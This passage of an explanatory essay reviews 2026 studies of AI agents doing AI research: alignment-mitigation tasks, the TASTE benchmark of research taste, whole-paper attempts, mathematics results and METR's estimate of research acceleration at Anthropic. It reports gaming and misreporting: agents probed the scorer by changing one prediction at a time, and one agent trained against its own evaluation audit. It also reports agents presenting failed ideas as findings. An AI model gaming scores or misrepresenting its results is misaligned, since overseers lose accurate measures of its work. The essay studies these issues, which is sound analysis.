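Some details suggest that the agents won more by testing ideas than by predicting which would work. When Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the results were much worse. Many ideas that sounded principled didn't work, and agents committed to them wasted computing on them when they would otherwise have switched after an early bad sign. The nine agents also crowded into a few approaches when they chose their own directions. They progressed faster and finished with a higher score when each started from a different direction. Wen and colleagues wonder whether this kind of research needs taste at all, or just diversity.

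The score probably also overstates the agents' achievement. They could submit unlimited answers, and they exploited this, for example by changing one prediction at a time to see whether the score went up. The best method also worked on new mathematics and coding problems, which is good evidence that it didn't just exploit the scoring. But when the researchers tried another top method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it gained half a point, too little to distinguish from noise.

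### The best of 150 attempts

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used a larger group of human researchers. It covered ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each kind, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods and tested each method on a small model with about half an hour of training. The agents shared their results and worked for up to 48 hours.

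The 28 human researchers had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The people never saw how their ideas performed, so they could not improve them. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, while there were only about four human ideas per failure. Suppose that the scores of both sides' ideas followed the same bell curve. The best of 150 ideas would typically be about 2.6 SD above the average, and the best of four about 1.1 SD above it, so the number of attempts alone would have given the agents a lead of about 1.5 SD. Chen and colleagues accept that their comparison is not direct, and read it as evidence that agents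 can supply promising methods on a scale that people can't match.

The 6.4 hours are better evidence about the agents' judgement. If the agents worked at an even pace, they would have tried about 20 methods by then, so the first few ideas they chose, before they had any results, usually did not beat the best human one. Up to that point they look like good but not superhuman researchers, and they pulled ahead once they could learn from their own experiments.

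Learning from results is also part of researcher quality, and the agents may be better at it than people. To find out, Chen and colleagues would have to let the human researchers run 150 experiments. That would be expensive, because the researchers were paid $150 an hour, while an agent costs about $4 an hour, not counting the graphics chips. A company with a fixed budget would prefer the agents even if each of their ideas were somewhat worse.

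Chen's agents did about equally well whether they began from a researcher's idea or chose their own direction. This seems to conflict with the earlier experiment, in which assigned directions helped. The difference may be that Chen's agents had read a survey of the literature first. The earlier experiment also gave each agent a different direction, which may have been what helped, but when Chen and colleagues gave five agents five different human ideas, that did not help either.

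In another test, on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a model slightly more capable than itself. It tried over 50 solutions, and the best reached 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, reached 72%. The agent came close with very little data, but it had practised on the same audit that measured its success.

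### Choosing between research proposals

All these tasks give the researcher a number after every trial, so the researcher needs much less judgement to decide whether an idea is worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgement without such a number. Ten AI safety researchers rated research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their ratings. *TASTE* then asked AI models to pick the higher-rated proposal in 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher had confidently rated one much higher than the other.

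The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time. The other models' results were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would score 77%, based on how often other people's ratings implied the same preference. Among the 50 pairs in which another researcher had rated both proposals, agreement was 83%.

With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so even Fable 5 only narrowly beat chance. Part of its shortfall seems to come from misunderstanding the task. The models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question better, although the instructions told raters not to focus on that. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. It also improved from 48% to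 60% overall when it had more time to reason.

The experts' own judgement was less consistent than one might infer from the 77%. When Baig and colleagues counted all the ratings made before discussion, not just the confident ones, they found that researchers agreed with one another about 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement came from misreading the proposals, but more came from different expectations about how well a technique would work or different views about what makes research valuable.

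### Why experts can't measure taste better than their own

A test like TASTE can show that a model has worse taste than experts, but it is nearly useless for showing that the model has better taste, because the experts' preferences are the answer key. The model loses a mark whenever it is right and the experts are wrong.

A calculation shows how little room the test leaves. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each expert identifies it with probability a, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

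agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Experts agree 77% of the time, which implies that a perfect judge would match the answer key about 87% of the time, only 10 points more than another expert. The margin of error is nearly as large, so 92 pairs could barely distinguish a perfect judge from an ordinary expert.

The result is worse if experts make the same mistakes. Suppose a shared false belief makes them all choose the wrong proposal in 20% of pairs, and their mistakes in the other pairs are independent. The table compares the two cases.

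| Judge | Score if experts' mistakes are independent | Score if experts share a mistake on 20% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 77% | 77% |
| Perfect judge | 87% | 66% |

In the second case, the perfect judge scores lower than the experts. A model that stopped repeating its teachers' false beliefs would appear to get worse. Researchers in the same small field read the same papers and often share supervisors, so they probably share some mistakes. Training a model to score well on such a test rewards it for copying those mistakes.

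Measuring taste above the human maximum therefore requires results instead of opinions. *TastyBench*, an early attempt, ranked 38 papers from early 2024 by how quickly they gained citations. The papers were all about training language models by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 then read a short description of each paper's main idea and compared the papers in pairs, but all three predicted the ranking poorly.

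Those models are now about a year old, and nobody has measured how well people do at the same task. Citations are also a doubtful measure of a paper's value, since famous authors attract more of them. And they come from other researchers, so a discovery the whole field overlooks gets a low score. The better test would be to carry out both proposals in each pair and see which achieves more, but a single comparison could take months of work.

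### Finding a better next step

Anthropic came closer to judging by results in a study of small decisions. From sessions in early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, it picked 129 moments when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked them to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then decided whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

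These percentages exaggerate the models' judgement, because Anthropic chose moments when the human had made a poor decision. In a separate set of 127 moments when the human's decision was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If the model wins 64% of the time against poor decisions and 20% against strong ones, it would win more than half the time overall only if more than about two-thirds of the human's decisions were poor, and researchers at a leading company presumably make fewer poor decisions than that.

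The improvement from 51% to 64% still suggests progress in the kind of judgement that researchers use every day. Knowing how the session ended lets the judge recognise some suggestions that were better than the human's. But nobody tried the model's suggestion, so the judge had to estimate where it would have led. Because the judge was Claude itself, it would rate a brilliant suggestion below the human's if it could not recognise the suggestion's merit.

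### Whole research projects

AI agents do much worse when they have to do a whole project with no score to guide them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use, and further credit for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

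They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help and had proposed research directions much like the authors'. But the agents ruled out their best ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and presented the failures as findings.

More time or money would probably not have helped, because both agents spent less than half of their model budget and gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. They asked other AI systems for dozens of reviews, none of which recommended acceptance, and responded mostly by adding caveats. The agents seemed unable to tell when a result was good enough or when to start again. In Shockley's terms, they were strong on most of the factors that multiply together to produce output, but very weak on one or two.

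Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI system's work. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. But a second system, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways on one of the questions. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

AI-written papers have passed blind peer review, including one at the main ACL conference in 2025. Kirgis and colleagues discount this because a developer can submit many papers and mention only the accepted ones, and because peer review is unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, one committee would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

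Anthropic argues that the missing judgement may matter less than it seems, because ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and in between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If so, a system that is superhuman at scored tasks could speed up AI research a great deal with only ordinary judgement. But someone still has to turn each problem into a task with a good way to score it, and people did this in all three experiments with scored tasks.

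### Mathematics

In mathematics, the judge doesn't have to be as able as the researcher, because a computer can check a formal proof even if no living mathematician could have found it.

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who marvels that AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but have since solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Mathematicians had previously settled only one of the seven Millennium problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Patel is presumably referring to OpenAI's claim in September 2026 about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs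 could contain errors.

If the Navier–Stokes result holds up, it will be the best evidence so far of high returns to ability above the human maximum. Many excellent mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades, so lack of time can't be the only reason they didn't solve it. The prize rules require a solution to appear in print and then win general acceptance over at least two years, so official recognition is a long way off.

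The 722 manuscripts are harder to interpret. The count measures only quantity, and doesn't show how many problems the model attempted or how much computing it used. A system that solves one problem in a hundred could produce hundreds of papers by trying enough of them. Patel attributes AI's success in mathematics partly to incredible persistence, which lets it make many easy discoveries that people had not got round to. He thinks AI research is similar and will soon speed up in the same way. But attempting a proof requires only thought, while testing most ideas in AI research requires a training run.

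### Has overall progress sped up?

If AI systems beat people at many research tasks, the companies that use them should be making faster progress. In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its research staff and did not meet the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration due to AI. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though it had not yet doubled the pace. A private version of Anthropic's August report put the central estimate of the speedup just below 2x.

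The newest evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data, including results from unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main finding that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, measured by an index of test scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, which would mean that AI alone made progress roughly 1.7 times as fast.

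The gain is much smaller than the gains on individual tasks, or those that Anthropic's staff report.

| Measure at Anthropic | Increase |
|---|---|
| Speed of training code, Mythos Preview | 52-fold |
| Code added per engineer per day, mid-2026 against 2024 | 8-fold |
| Staff's estimate of their own productivity, March 2026 | 4-fold |
| Staff's estimate of their own productivity, October 2026 | about 12-fold |
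| Rate of improvement in test scores | 1.9-fold |

Staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, and METR considers their answers very weak evidence. Or they may be right about their own work, while other parts of the process slow the company down. Anthropic found that once AI wrote most of its code, human review of that code became a bottleneck. Computing may be another. In the compute-bottleneck formula, with equal weight on computing and labour, 12 times as much labour makes research 1.8 times as fast if ρ is −1 (a severe bottleneck), and 4 times as much makes it 1.9 times as fast if ρ is −0.155 (a mild one). The observed pace could therefore reflect either a large or a modest gain in productivity, depending on how severe the bottleneck is.

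The 1.9 is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Automated researchers do best on these same tasks. Outsiders can't resolve the uncertainty because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

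The technologist Ramez Naam argued in September that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research was still weak. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. His reasons, as listed on Noahpinion, include OpenAI data showing that AI could automate only short pieces of research, and the lack of any visible acceleration. METR's assessment weakens the last reason, at least for Anthropic. It does not refute his main claim, because progress can double in speed and then stay at the new pace.

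The acceleration is also weak evidence about returns to researcher quality. Anthropic's staff told METR that they use AI mainly as an assistant, with people still in charge of the research. Most of the gain could come from cheap, fast labour that writes code and runs experiments, which don't require better judgement than a human's. A company could isolate the effect of quality by giving each new model the same research problems, number of experiments and number of copies, then comparing what the models discover. Anthropic's training-code task is close to this design, but it covers only one narrow skill.
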